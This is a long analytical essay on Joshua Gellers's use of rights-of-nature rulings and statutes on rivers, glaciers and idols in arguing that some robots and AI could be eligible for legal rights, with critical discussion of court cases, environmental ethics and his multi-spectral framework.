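# Joshua Gellers's use of rights-of-nature law in the case for robot and AI rights

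## What Gellers argues and the legal ideas behind it

Rights of nature are laws and court rulings that treat rivers, ecosystems or nature as a whole as holders of legal rights. Ecuador wrote such rights into its 2008 constitution, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Joshua Gellers, a political scientist at the University of North Florida, thinks this body of law bears on whether a robot or a computer program could hold rights. He concludes that some machines could be eligible for some rights in some contexts. Lawmakers and judges gave rivers legal rights without first settling whether a river has a mind, and Gellers argues that lacking a humanlike mind need not disqualify a machine either. He does not contend that the robots and AI systems now in use hold rights.

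### From environmental law to robots

Gellers worked on environmental issues before he turned to machines. According to the ASU+GSV Summit's speaker biography, *Josh Gellers*, he earned a master's degree in climate and society at Columbia University and a doctorate in political science at the University of California, Irvine, and his first book was *The Global Emergence of Constitutional Environmental Rights* (2017). The University of North Florida lists environmental law ahead of political science among his fields, though he is now also its first AI faculty fellow, according to TEDxJacksonville's *Josh Gellers, PhD*.

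Gellers makes his fullest argument about robots in *Rights for Robots* (Gellers, 2021), which Routledge published in 2020 with a 2021 copyright date. He starts from two trends. The first is that engineers are building robots that look and act more like people. In 2017 Saudi Arabia even announced citizenship for a humanoid called Sophia, which critics dismissed as marketing. The second is that courts and legislatures have been recognising rights in rivers, in nature and occasionally in animals. Gellers first asks whether robots can have rights, then narrows the question to the conditions under which some robots might be eligible for moral or legal rights. He defines a robot as a nonhuman mechanical entity that runs on some form of AI, but he uses "robot", "AI" and "intelligent machine" largely interchangeably, so the argument is meant to cover software too.

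Gellers uses philosophical analysis, a comparison of court cases on animals and on nature, and interviews. He put structured questions to eight people who build or study robots, six of them during two weeks of fieldwork in Tokyo in August 2019 and two by email. He acknowledges that so few interviews cannot support firm conclusions, and he refers to them only occasionally, basing his legal argument on the court cases.

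Other writers, including the philosopher David Gunkel, had noted the parallel between rivers and robots in passing, but nobody had examined it at length before Gellers. This fits Harris's (2022) finding in *The History of AI Rights Research* that people working on the moral and legal standing of machines often seemed unaware of colleagues with overlapping interests, even though environmental ethics is one of the field's older influences.

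In *Consider the Xenobot*, published in its final form in January 2026, Gellers and Magdalena Hoły-Łuczaj argue that intelligent machines can and should be "morally considerable", meaning that they ought to count in moral decisions. They are responding to environmental philosophers who exclude machines for being neither alive nor natural. Their moral claim is bolder than the legal one in Gellers's earlier book.

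### Legal persons, legal rights and moral rights

A legal person is any entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Living human beings are natural persons, and companies are the usual example of an artificial person. Calling something a legal person doesn't imply that it has an inner life. Gellers opens his chapter on personhood by quoting the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote that "person" "signifies what law makes it signify", and the history Gellers then recounts supports Dewey's claim.

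American admiralty courts let an injured party sue a ship itself, or proceed *in rem*. In an 1844 case over the brig *Malek Adhel*, Justice Joseph Story treated the ship as the offender even though its owner had neither authorised nor wanted the offence. This was practical because a ship moves between jurisdictions and its owner may live in another country, but a court can seize the ship. Gellers concludes that judges acted out of expediency and not from any belief about what a ship is, although sailors had long given ships names and called them "she".

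Corporate personhood in the United States has an odder origin, and it did not depend on showing that a company thinks. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), the Supreme Court decided a tax dispute on a technical point of California law. The court's reporter, Bancroft Davis, then added to the published case a remark by Chief Justice Morrison Waite that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection applied to corporations. Scholars still dispute whether the remark is legitimate precedent.

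Personhood can also vary in extent. Gellers takes up a suggestion by the philosopher John Tasioulas that a machine might have a form of personhood with a modest set of rights and responsibilities, far more limited than a human's. Lawmakers can also grant rights without granting personhood. In *Nature and the Law* (2025), Gellers distinguishes jurisdictions that make natural entities legal persons from those that give them legal rights directly.

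Legal rights exist because some legal system recognises them. Moral rights are claims that hold whatever the legislature has done, and the two can come apart in either direction. Many people think cruelty wrongs a dog even where the law classes the dog as property; a company has enforceable rights, yet few would say that winding it up wrongs the company for its own sake. Gellers complains that writers on robots slip from one sort of right to the other without explaining the connection. His example is a 2017 article by Joanna Bryson and two co-authors, who reason, on his reading, that robots lack consciousness, so nobody can owe them moral duties, so they cannot be legal persons. A railroad company fails the same test and is a legal person all the same. (Bryson and her co-authors also warn that people could use a legally independent robot to dodge liability, and the example of the railroad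 does nothing to answer that.)

Who can hold rights also depends on what rights are for. On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over duties that other people owe, so the holder must be able to insist on those duties or waive them. On the interest theory, a right protects an interest important enough to justify putting duties on others. Gellers prefers the interest theory because it leaves more room for nonhumans, especially in versions that count the interests of a whole ecosystem. But it is much harder to say what interests a machine would have than to describe a river's interest in staying clean, so the interest theory alone provides only limited support for robot rights.

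### Properties or relations

Philosophers who debate the standing of machines mostly disagree about where standing comes from. On the properties approach, an entity's moral or legal status depends on its own properties, such as consciousness, sentience or autonomy. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues for AI rights largely on this basis, holding that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. On the relational approach, status depends on an entity's relations with people and its surroundings. Gunkel holds that we find ourselves answering to another being before we know what it is. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist and one of Gellers's interviewees, observes that people grow attached to social robots and are upset to see them abused. She proposes protective rules modelled on animal welfare law, though she does not propose rights for robots.

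Gellers leans toward the relational side but concedes that properties can never be left out entirely, because how we relate to a thing depends partly on what it seems to be like. Someone can also hold that relations matter without accepting that robots may have rights. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, for example, start from human relations and lived experience and conclude that robots are not the kind of being to which anyone could grant or deny rights, though Gellers calls their paper contradictory.

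Gellers rejects consciousness as the test for rights mainly because nobody can administer it. Theorists disagree about whether consciousness is a subject's inner states of feeling and awareness, a feature of all matter, a causal interaction between an agent and the outside world, or something that comes in degrees. Whichever definition they choose, they face the problem of other minds, which is that no one can directly observe another's experience. The roboticists he questioned did not resolve the problem. Takayuki Kanda said that consciousness requires a full understanding of the world and that AI was still struggling to identify objects. Yoshikazu Kanamiya said the field had no appropriate model of consciousness to work with. Kanda's point about identifying objects has become outdated since 2019, but Kanamiya's still holds.

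Gellers finds sentience, the capacity to suffer or enjoy, easier to define but disputed in other ways. The ecological philosopher Warwick Fox argues that plants have an interest in staying alive without feeling anything, which would make sentience only one of several sources of interests. Steven Wise, who litigated for animals in American courts, thought common-law judges would accept autonomy, but not sentience, as enough for legal personhood. Research on plants has also made it less certain which organisms are sentient.

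These objections are not equally strong. A court does need a test it can apply, and consciousness is a poor one. But a property can be hard to detect and still be what matters morally. Most people who condemn tormenting a cat do so because the cat suffers, and they would not change their minds if they learned that philosophers disagree about how to define suffering. Gellers has shown that consciousness is an awkward test for rights, which is all his legal argument needs, but he has not shown that it is morally irrelevant.

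### Stone, Douglas and Tamaqua

The rights of nature movement draws on two sources. One is Indigenous thought, such as the Andean idea of *sumak kawsay*, or living well, which stresses reciprocity between people and nature. The other is Christopher Stone's 1972 American law review article "Should Trees Have Standing?", which proposed legal rights for natural objects and for the natural environment as a whole. As Gellers summarises it, Stone set four conditions for an entity to hold a legal right: an authoritative body is willing to review actions that threaten it, it can bring its own legal action, the court takes account of injury to it, and any relief the court orders benefits it. Institutions can meet all four conditions. The entity must be capable of injury and benefit, but it doesn't have to feel or think.

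Stone's timing was deliberate. The staff of the *Southern California Law Review* placed his article in a special issue that Justice William O. Douglas was to review, and Douglas read an early version before the Supreme Court ruled in *Sierra Club v. Morton*. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, was trying to stop a development in Mineral King Valley in California. The majority held that the club lacked standing, the entitlement to bring a case, because it had alleged a general injury rather than a particular one. Douglas dissented, arguing that the valley should be able to sue for its own preservation and that the case should be called *Mineral King v. Morton*. He pointed out that the law already treated ships and corporations as persons when that was convenient, and argued that it should do the same for a river, with people who had a meaningful relation to the river speaking on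 its behalf.

Gellers describes this dissent as a practical application of the rights of nature in a Supreme Court decision. That overstates its effect, because a dissent does not decide the case and this one did not make Mineral King a plaintiff.

Legislation came much later. In 2006 Tamaqua, a borough in Pennsylvania, became the first municipality to adopt a rights of nature ordinance, because it wanted to stop corporations from dumping sewage sludge. The ordinance provides that residents, "natural communities, and ecosystems shall be considered to be 'persons'" for the enforcement of their civil rights. The Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund, a public interest law firm that helped with the effort, went on to advise the drafters of Ecuador's constitution. By 2018 nearly a hundred American municipalities had passed such ordinances or had them pending.

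### The argument in steps

The following is a reconstruction of Gellers's legal argument from passages in several chapters of the book, since he never lays it out as premises and a conclusion.

1. Lawmakers and courts have made natural entities legal persons without testing them for a mind.
2. Their grounds were societal need and people's ties to the entity, and neither ground applies only to natural things.
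3. So the lack of a humanlike mind does not by itself bar an artifact, a thing made by people, from legal personhood.

Gellers writes that in the nature cases, new legal subjects emerged "without the requisite agonizing" over their morally significant properties. This supports step 1, but step 1 is not enough alone, because someone could accept it and reply that the law admits things with minds and things in nature, and that a robot is neither. Step 2 is meant to block this reply, and most of the dispute over Gellers's analogy is about whether it does.

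In Gellers's argument, societal need means that making something a legal person solves a problem for a community, as it did with companies and ships. He considers this a risky basis for legal personhood. Judges who rely on it tend to act only after the damage is done, and unelected judges who stretch a legal category to address a social problem can be accused of overriding the public. Still, he sees nothing that prevents nonhumans from gaining some form of legal recognition where it serves society's goals.

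Ships and companies are already legal persons, and they are artifacts of a sort. One reason Gellers might still need rivers is that the legal personhood of ships and companies serves people. A company consists of people, and the law made ships persons largely so that someone could collect damages. A river's rights are supposed to protect the river itself, which is closer to what advocates of robot rights have in mind.

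Lawyers ordinarily use "precedent" to mean an earlier ruling that a later court must follow or at least weigh. No river case binds a court hearing a case about a robot. A judgment from Ecuador has no authority over a judge in Florida, and Tamaqua's ordinance applies only within the borough. The river cases are precedents only in the sense that ships and corporations were for Douglas, because they show that a legal system can give rights to something that isn't human.

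Gellers calls the reasoning in the rights-of-nature cases reactive, eclectic and tied to its context, "hardly a portable recipe" even for protecting other rivers. Environmental destruction gave the judges an urgent reason to act, and he leaves open whether judges would make the same effort for a robot.

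## What the rulings and statutes on nature decided

Gellers first argues that the law has made natural entities legal persons without testing them for a mind. In the chapter *The rights of nature*, he supports this with four court rulings, one from Ecuador, one from Colombia and two from the Indian state of Uttarakhand. None of the judges asked whether a river or a glacier could think or feel, but they differed over what else might count as a legal person. India's Supreme Court has suspended the ruling that gives the strongest support for machine rights.

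### Ecuador and Colombia

Article 71 of Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature directly, without calling it a person. In the translation Rahul Ranjan uses in *Rivers in the Court*, nature, or Pacha Mama, has a right to "integral respect for its existence" and to the maintenance and regeneration of its life cycles, structure, functions and evolutionary processes. Pacha Mama is an Andean idea often translated as Mother Earth, though it also stands for a way of living in harmony with nature. These rights do not depend on nature having a mind. But the drafters were thinking of living systems, and it is hard to see what a right to regenerate its life cycles would do for a computer program.

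The world's first successful lawsuit over nature's rights concerned a project to widen the road between Vilcabamba and Quinara, in southern Ecuador. Two private complainants, Richard Wheeler and Eleanor Huddle, argued that the project was violating the Vilcabamba River's own rights by dumping rock into it. The developers had no environmental impact assessment, planning permits or plan for the debris. The river narrowed and ran faster, and people living along it suffered erosion and floods. On March 30, 2011, the provincial court in Loja ruled in favour of Wheeler and Huddle, granted an injunction and held the provincial government liable.

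The judges relied on Article 71 and on the idea that injuries to nature are "generational injuries", which also harm people not yet born. They quoted at length from a speech by Alberto Acosta, a former president of Ecuador's constituent assembly, who held that ecosystems have value independent of their usefulness to people. Gellers calls this outlook ecocentric, meaning that whole ecosystems, including their non-living parts, matter in their own right. He notes that the court gave rights to ecosystems and natural communities rather than to individual natural things, and he thinks the decision leaves little room for anything that isn't natural. *Wheeler* is therefore a poor model for robot rights, because a robot is a single manufactured object.

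In Colombia, Indigenous and Afro-descendent communities wanted to stop illegal mining and logging along the Atrato River, which they said was polluting the water and endangering their children. They used an *acción de tutela*, a streamlined procedure for claims that public authorities have violated fundamental rights. Several government bodies rejected the claim before an official from the ombudsman's office took it up on the communities' behalf and it reached the Constitutional Court. The claimants pleaded their own rights, including those to life, health, water and territory, but in 2016 the court went further and found that nature is "a subject of rights".

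The Colombian judges reached their decision by comparing human-centred, life-centred and ecocentric readings of the constitution and finding support for the ecocentric reading in the court's earlier decisions. They also relied on "biocultural rights", under which ethnic communities act as guardians of their territories and natural resources according to their own laws and customs, so the people who live with a river should look after it. Gellers concludes that nature may have rights in Colombia but that nobody may go to court over them unless people are affected too. He thinks the court's respect for Indigenous ideas could allow rights for culturally significant things, whatever they are made of, but he concedes that the judges did not make this point. His table of the four cases lists both Latin American ones as covering only natural entities.

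### The Ganges, the glaciers and Hindu idols

Judges Rajiv Sharma and Alok Singh issued both Indian rulings, ten days apart, in March 2017. The first case began with a petition Mohammed Salim filed in 2014 about illegal construction on government land. By 2017 the dispute also covered two state governments' failure to help set up a management board for the Ganges. According to research that Ranjan cites, neither the petition nor the hearings up to December 2016 addressed the rights of nature, so the judges seem to have introduced the subject themselves.

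In *Mohd. Salim Vs. State of Uttarakhand and Ors* (2017), the High Court of Uttarakhand granted the Ganges and the Yamuna legal personhood because the rivers were losing "their very existence", Hindus hold both sacred, and they sustain communities "from mountains to sea". The judges drew on the law on idols to justify granting this status.

Indian courts have long treated a consecrated Hindu idol as a juristic person, the Indian term for a nonhuman legal person. The idol can own property and owe tax, and a human manager, the *shebait*, acts for it much as a guardian acts for a child. Sharma and Singh quoted a 1999 Supreme Court decision that distinguished images worshippers discover in nature from those people make, which must be consecrated. Through consecration, "a simple piece of wood or stone may become the image or idol".

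A carved idol is an artifact, so this older law arguably helps Gellers more than the river cases do. However, the Supreme Court justices attributed the idol's personhood to worship rather than to the object, writing that the "bent of mind" that consecrates the image is what matters. That fits the relational approach well, because the idol's status depends on how people relate to it. It also means that the idol cases don't support personhood for a robot that nobody reveres.

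Gellers relies on broader wording a little later in the judgment, which says that a juristic person may be "any entity, living inanimate, objects or things" and that courts recognise one to serve the needs and faith of society. He takes this to mean that anything could become a legal person if society had a good enough reason. Sharma and Singh took the phrase from a Supreme Court decision, *Shriomani Gurudwara Prabandhak Committee, Amritsar Vs. Shri Som Nath Dass & Ors* (2000), which considered whether the Guru Granth Sahib, the Sikh scripture, could be a juristic person and so hold the property that its followers gave it. In the passage that the High Court copied, the Supreme Court added the condition that a thing gains this status "when it is recognised by the society as such".

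Sharma and Singh appointed three officials to speak for the rivers: the director of the central government's Ganges programme, and the chief secretary and advocate general of Uttarakhand. The choice was odd because they had rebuked Uttarakhand in the same judgment for its "non-governance" of the river.

The second ruling, *Glaciers*, grew out of a complaint by Lalit Miglani, an advocate at the court, that the authorities had failed to prevent pollution of the Ganges. After the first ruling, Miglani asked the judges to extend it to the Himalayas, glaciers, streams and other bodies of water. Their declaration, which Dialogue Earth reproduces in *Indian regional court gives rights to nature*, went beyond his request to include air, meadows, jungles and waterfalls. The judges held that bodies of water have an intrinsic right not to be polluted, and that harm to any of these entities counts in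 law as harm to a human being. They drew on Indian law, environmental science, international law and a New Zealand statute about a forest. As in the first case, they acted under *parens patriae*, the state's power to protect those who cannot represent themselves.

Gellers finds more support for machine personhood in the two Indian cases than in the two Latin American ones. The Latin American cases give grounds for making natural entities legal persons, while the Indian ones, he writes, "unequivocally support recognizing artefactual entities, such as intelligent machines", provided society needs it. The ranking is right, but "unequivocally" is too strong. The Indian judges were ruling on rivers and glaciers, and neither case required them to decide whether a manufactured object could be a person. Their remarks on that question are therefore *obiter dicta*, comments that later courts may find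 persuasive but need not follow. The decisions about idols are firmer support, because the courts in those cases had to decide the legal status of a made object.

### The Supreme Court's stay

In endnote 60 of the same chapter, Gellers cites a BBC news story to report that India's Supreme Court overturned the Ganges ruling and agreed with the state government that the ruling was "legally unsustainable". If he were right, the case he uses to extend his argument from rivers to artifacts would have no legal force, and a reader who skipped the endnotes would not know it.

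The Supreme Court stayed the ruling but did not overturn it. In a two-sentence order on July 7, 2017, *The State of Uttarakhand & Ors. Versus Mohd. Salim & Ors*, the justices issued notice to the other side and directed that, in the meantime, "the operation of the impugned order shall remain stayed". They gave no reasons. A stay suspends a ruling while an appeal is pending and leaves open whether the ruling was correct. The phrase about the ruling being unsustainable came from the state's lawyers, as the legal news site Bar and Bench reported at the time. Gopal Krishna (2017), in *Misreporting on rivers juristic, legal persons and living entities*, complained that the press had wrongly suggested that the court had declared that the rivers were not living entities.

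In November 2017, an office report from the Supreme Court's registry for a related appeal, *Smt. Mahmuda Vs Mohd. Salim and others* (2017), listed two petitions by the state as pending. No final ruling appears to have followed. Ranjan, who cites work from as late as 2024, expects the stay to remain in place. He also reports that the court stayed the *Glaciers* ruling in the same summer, although the order of July 7 concerns only the Ganges case. Eight years after the judgment, according to the magazine Tatsat Chronicle, no government had implemented or even examined the idea.

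The stay weakens the first step of Gellers's argument, because he cannot cite the Ganges as a river that is now a legal person in India. It does less to weaken the step from rivers to artifacts, because it did not suspend the Supreme Court's 2000 decision, which used the phrase "objects or things", or the older idol cases. An advocate for robots in India would do better to cite those decisions than the Ganges ruling.

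The state's objections would trouble that advocate more. Uttarakhand argued that it was unclear who would have to compensate flood victims, since the High Court had given the rivers a person's liabilities as well as rights. It also objected that the rivers flow through other states. The liability problem would be worse for a robot that injured someone, because robots, unlike rivers, have manufacturers and owners who would want to shift their liability to the robot.

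Indian judges have kept making such declarations. Ranjan lists a 2018 ruling that gave legal personhood to all animals, a 2020 ruling on the Sukhna lake in Chandigarh, and a 2022 ruling by the Madras High Court declaring all of nature to be living. Rajiv Sharma, who co-wrote the Ganges judgment, also sat on the 2018 and 2020 cases, so much of the Indian case law reflects one judge's convictions. None of these later rulings concerns a manufactured thing.

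### The Whanganui River

New Zealand's lawmakers have moved more slowly, and their statutes are in force. The Uttarakhand judges cited the Te Urewera Act of 2014. According to a law blog's post, *Whanganui Personhood* (2017), the act made an 821-square-mile forest, the ancestral homeland of the Tūhoe people, a legal entity that holds title to itself and has a board to represent it. The Whanganui River gained similar status three years later. Gellers mentions the Whanganui in his book but does not analyse it as a case, though other writers on robot rights cite it often.

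The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* is one of the clearest examples in rights-of-nature law of legal personhood serving a societal need. It settled claims by Whanganui Iwi, the Māori people of the river, over the Crown's conduct toward the river before September 1992. The two sides signed a deed in 2014, and the Act records the Crown's acknowledgements and apology. The settlement also provided $80 million in redress and a $30 million fund for the river's health, according to Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act*. Miriama Cribb and two co-authors, whom Ranjan quotes, describe legal personhood here as "a workaround to the complicated issue of ownership". The Crown's parts of the riverbed went to the new legal person, so neither side had to concede them to the other.

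The new legal person is Te Awa Tupua, which Parliament defined as "an indivisible and living whole" that includes the river's entire length and its "physical and metaphysical elements". Two people share the office of Te Pou Tupua, which acts as its "human face". The tribes with interests in the river nominate one and the Crown nominates the other, but both must act in the interests of Te Awa Tupua. In 2017, the Whanganui Chronicle reported that the first two were Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira. The Act leaves existing private property rights in the river unchanged and creates no rights to the water, so Te Awa Tupua owns much of the riverbed but not the water.

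Thomas Basbøll, who blogs about academic writing, thinks that Gellers and Gunkel have misread this law. In *I Am the Text. The Text is Me* (2022), he points out that Parliament declared Te Awa Tupua a legal person, not the Whanganui River. Te Awa Tupua includes metaphysical elements and, on his reading, the communities that belong to the river. In Western legal terms, he considers it a corporation tied to a place, "much like an incorporated town". Chris Finlayson, the minister who negotiated the settlement, compared it to companies and family trusts. Basbøll concludes that the watercourse on the map has no rights, and that a similar law for AI would never give rights "to an algorithm or a database itself". He argues that people would have to incorporate something larger, with a human to represent it. Basbøll later added that the legal philosopher Visa Kurki makes a very similar argument about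 the river, and that Gellers had said on Twitter that he was disappointed with the scholarship behind the post.

The Act's wording gives Basbøll some support. Parliament defined "Whanganui River" as bodies of water and their beds, and separately defined "Te Awa Tupua" as the legal person. It also described Te Awa Tupua as a single entity made up of "many elements and communities".

The best reply is that the legal person, Te Awa Tupua, includes the river. The commentary on the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* says the bill "declares the Whanganui River as Te Awa Tupua". Finlayson, despite the talk of companies, also spoke of "granting legal personality to a river", as quoted in *New Zealand river recognised as 'legal person'* (2017). Gerrard Albert, a spokesman for Whanganui Iwi, told the Whanganui Chronicle that his people had always seen the river as one living being,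 with its bed, banks, waters and fish. From that point of view, the "mere river" that Basbøll says has no rights is a Western abstraction, and Parliament had no reason to legislate for it. The comparison with a company also fails because the representatives serve different interests. Directors run a company largely for its shareholders, while Te Pou Tupua must promote the health and well-being of Te Awa Tupua itself.

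This reply defends the river example but not the whole analogy. Even if Basbøll is entirely right, Parliament made the river a legal person without asking whether it has a mind, which is all the first step of Gellers's argument requires. But Basbøll casts doubt on the reason for preferring rivers to companies as a precedent, which is that the law protects a river for its own sake. The Act protects a river together with the people who say "I am the River and the River is me". A robot would need a community that could say something comparable about it, and the Whanganui tribes took more than a century to win a claim of that kind.

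### Gellers's cautions

Gellers warns that four cases are too few for general conclusions about whether rights-of-nature law can extend legal personhood to new kinds of entities, and he calls his ranking tentative. He also chose "a few celebrated cases", and in all four the judges affirmed nature's rights. The cases therefore show that a court can give rights to something without a mind, but not how often courts refuse. According to a study that Ranjan quotes, courts in Ecuador have interpreted nature's rights inconsistently since 2012 and have at times contradicted one another.

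Gellers also cautions that every complaint arose from alleged harm to people, and that only people can bring such cases to court. The link to human harm is clearest in *Wheeler*, where residents were flooded, and in the Atrato case. It is weaker in the Ganges case, where the petition began with illegal building. If the pattern held for machines, judges would consider a robot's rights only when someone with a stake in the robot had suffered a loss, and they might well decide that compensating the owner was enough.

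Gellers passes quickly over one more difficulty. The judges and legislators never asked whether a river has a mind, but they repeatedly called rivers alive. Sharma and Singh described the Ganges and Yamuna as "breathing, living", and Te Awa Tupua is a "living whole". A critic could argue that the rivers received rights because they were considered alive, whereas Gellers thinks the decisions did not depend on any property of the rivers. The legal scholar Erin O'Donnell, whom Ranjan quotes, partly answers this objection by pointing out that the law recognises many plants, animals and fungi as living without treating them as persons, so being alive does not guarantee legal rights. Being alive is not a requirement either, since Indian courts gave personhood to idols of wood and stone.

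## How Gellers extends the argument from nature to machines

Gellers next argues that manufactured things could be given rights on the same grounds judges used for rivers, namely societal need and people's ties to the entity. The four rulings he examines cannot support this step alone, because none of the judges redefined nature to include the built environment. Gellers suggests that Indian judges may not have needed to, since courts there can recognise any object as a person, whether or not it is natural. For other countries, he draws on environmental ethics, legal scholarship and Indigenous thought to argue that robots can belong in the same moral and legal world as rivers. He then proposes a method for deciding which robots might qualify for which kinds of personhood.

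### Biocentrism and ecocentrism

Biocentrism is the view that every living thing matters in its own right. The philosopher Paul Taylor, who developed it in the 1980s, reasoned that any organism has a good of its own. Drought is bad for an oak whether or not anyone cares about the oak. Taylor called the value that comes from having such a good "inherent worth" and held that people have duties toward whatever has it. He distinguished inherent worth from the value that a thing, or even a place, has because people cherish it.

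Taylor briefly considered machines that regulate themselves and pursue goals, and he excluded them because their goals come from the people who programmed them. When a thermostat keeps a room warm, for example, the goal belongs to the people in the room. Yet in a footnote he allowed that if machines came to function as human brains do, people might well think they deserved moral consideration. Gellers finds the footnote odd because it makes thinking matter, although under Taylor's theory an oak doesn't have to think to deserve moral consideration.

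In 1987 Christopher Stone predicted that as programs grew more complex, it would be harder to trace their outputs to any programmer's intentions. He was right, and developers now train AI systems without specifying most of what they will do. But a machine can be unpredictable without having a good of its own. A roulette wheel, for example, is unpredictable, but no result is good or bad for it.

Taylor reserved moral rights for humans, though he thought plants and animals could have legal ones. Gellers is inconsistent about what this means for machines. In the same paragraph, he writes that biocentrism gives legal rights to inorganic beings and that machines could have moral or legal rights only under ecocentrism. The second statement is closer to Taylor's view.

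Ecocentrists value whole ecosystems and pay more attention to the relations within them than to the traits of each member. Gellers relies mainly on deep ecology, a movement the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess founded in the 1970s. Naess used "life" broadly enough to include rivers and landscapes, and thought all such beings have a right to live and flourish. Where their interests conflict, he gave weight to how vital each interest is and how close the being is to us, including how close we feel to it. Gellers reasons that people could apply these tests to almost anything. A machine might have a claim to go on existing if it mattered to a culture, was vulnerable to threats that could stop it working, and was lifelike enough for people to care whether it survived.

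Gellers concedes that extending the argument from nature to machines takes "some creative interpretation", but it takes a good deal. In their article on xenobots, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj call deep ecology "a rather difficult ally" for robots. They acknowledge that deep ecologists give moral consideration to inanimate things because those things are natural, meaning that they originated independently of people. Unlike a river, a robot cannot meet that condition, because people make it.

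Ecocentrism also gives individuals little protection. Aldo Leopold, the American conservationist whose writing inspired it, judged actions by whether they help keep the community of living things whole, stable and beautiful. A forester who agrees with Leopold may shoot deer to save the trees, and would have no more reason to spare a robot than a deer.

### Nature and the built environment

Gellers therefore needs to show that being natural does not matter, and he tries to do this by denying that natural and artificial things are separate kinds. He takes his main argument from the philosopher Steven Vogel, who thinks people have altered the planet so thoroughly that the environment anyone encounters is "always already a built environment". Vogel also rejects the usual way of distinguishing artifacts from nature, which is that people intended them, because artifacts have effects that nobody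 intended. He concludes that the distinction is "ontologically meaningless", meaning that it does not divide the world into two kinds of thing.

Gellers adds ideas from critical environmental law, a radical school of legal theory. Andreas Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos, one of its leading writers, replaces the separate persons and objects of ordinary law with "assemblages", shifting combinations of people, organisms and things. Everything in an assemblage is vulnerable simply because it is there, and nothing ranks above anything else. Gellers also takes from New Materialism, a movement in philosophy, the claim that all matter, living or not, has some capacity to act. He argues that if everything has agency, the law cannot use agency to decide what counts as a person.

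Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, holds that artifacts are "discontinuous from nature". Gellers sees this view as a leftover from the old division between humans and nature. The environmental philosopher Keekok Lee takes a position between the two, arguing that things are artifacts to different degrees, depending on their materials and how much human effort went into them.

Lee's view is the most plausible of the three. Even if the boundary between natural and artificial is blurred, a dammed river is plainly less a product of human work than a microchip is. Without engineers, the Whanganui would still reach the sea, but nobody would build another robot. Bryson's side also has a practical argument that holds even if Vogel is right about what exists. People choose which robots to build and how, so they are responsible for a robot in a way that nobody is responsible for a river. In *Legal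 personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026), Bryson still opposes making artifacts legal persons.

Being part of the environment does not give a thing rights. In the Vilcabamba River case, the court protected the river from rock that road builders had dumped in it, even though the rock was also part of the environment.

Another problem is that a legal right needs a holder, which can be hard to identify in an assemblage. One of Gellers's examples is a swarm of insect-like military drones, in which he thinks humans, animals and technology have fused so completely that it makes no sense to pick out individuals. The whole assemblage could hold the right, as Te Awa Tupua holds its rights, but the right would then belong to something larger than the robot.

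### Kinship with machines

Gellers has another argument for giving robots standing, which does not require a new definition of nature. Many Indigenous peoples regard animals, land and objects as relatives to whom they owe duties, and some writers have extended the idea to computers. In "Making Kin with the Machines" (2018), Jason Edward Lewis and three co-authors describe a circle of relationships that could include background programs, robot dogs and eventually strong AI. One of them, a Plains Cree scholar, writes that "all things have a place in our circle of kinship". In Lakota thought, an object can have properties such as consciousness because of the spirits in it and the raw materials it is made from, so a robot's metal might matter. Followers of Shinto, the Japanese religion, believe that both natural and human-made things have spirits.

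Kinship appeals to Gellers because it is the least human-centred of the criteria he considers, but he also sees practical problems with it. Legal borders do not match cultural ones, so a judge may not know whose idea of kinship to apply, and judges from outside a tradition may fall back on human interests.

Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj report that reactions to the idea of kinship with AI among members of other Native tribes have ranged from qualified support to vehement opposition. Scholars of ubuntu, an African philosophy that ties personhood to relations with others, also disagree. Some would give moral standing to a robot that relates well to people and fills a social role, while others would refuse if attention to robots got in the way of human relations. Gellers can therefore show that some Indigenous and non-Western thinkers would accept machines as kin or give them moral standing, but not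 that their communities agree.

### The multi-spectral framework

In the last chapter of *Rights for Robots*, Gellers examines the usual tests for rights, including consciousness, dignity and kinship, and finds none adequate alone. For instance, societal need might justify legal status but not moral status, and people differ greatly in how readily they see human traits in machines. Gellers uses the tests together in his multi-spectral framework, which matches six factors to four kinds of personhood.

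| Kind of personhood | Factors | What the factors cover |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Mentality | Consciousness, sentience and intentionality (having aims) |
| Moral | Autonomy | Intelligence, rationality, responsibility and will |
| Legal | Capacity and utility | The ability to hold rights, burdens and entitlements; the practical reasons for making the entity a legal person |
| Relational | Contextuality and physicality | The entity's place in its social and ecological surroundings; its materials and how it appears to others |

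No factor has a minimum, and each can matter more in one setting than in another. Relational personhood tends to come first, because how people encounter an entity influences whether they consider it for the other kinds of personhood. The framework considers traits such as sentience according to how they appear to those dealing with the entity in a particular setting. Gellers calls these "properties-as-they-appear-to-us", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh.

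A judge or legislator deciding on legal personhood would look at an entity's capacity and utility in context. Gellers writes that a robot with sufficient "capacity and/or utility" may qualify. Because of the "or", a company could qualify on usefulness alone. Gellers then adds an ethical standard for deciding which rights the entity should have. Those rights should promote inclusion, compassion and resilience, and reduce injustice and inequality.

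Gellers describes the framework and the ethic as "menus, not quadratic equations". The description is fair, but it also points to a weakness, because he asks for "sufficient" capacity or utility but declines to set a threshold. Two judges could therefore agree on every fact about a robot and still reach opposite results.

### Fi-Do and the stolen charging station

Gellers applies the framework to an imaginary robot dog. An elderly woman who lives alone and has lost much of her sight buys the dog and names it Fi-Do, short for "Fidelity-to-Dog". She talks to it throughout the day, and it barks back and cuddles up to her. While she is out, a burglar steals some of her valuables, including Fi-Do's expensive charging station. She can no longer recharge the dog, and it stops working. Gellers asks whether Fi-Do has rights and, if so, whether the burglar violated them.

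Fi-Do feels nothing, so a test based only on sentience would exclude it. Gellers's framework starts instead with contextuality, where the dog's case is strongest. The woman has named the dog, relies on it for company and may consider it a member of her household, perhaps in a society that gives dogs and technology spiritual value. Fi-Do also depends on others to charge it, which Gellers treats as a form of vulnerability. He says little about its physicality, though its bark and touch presumably matter more than its looks to an owner with poor sight.

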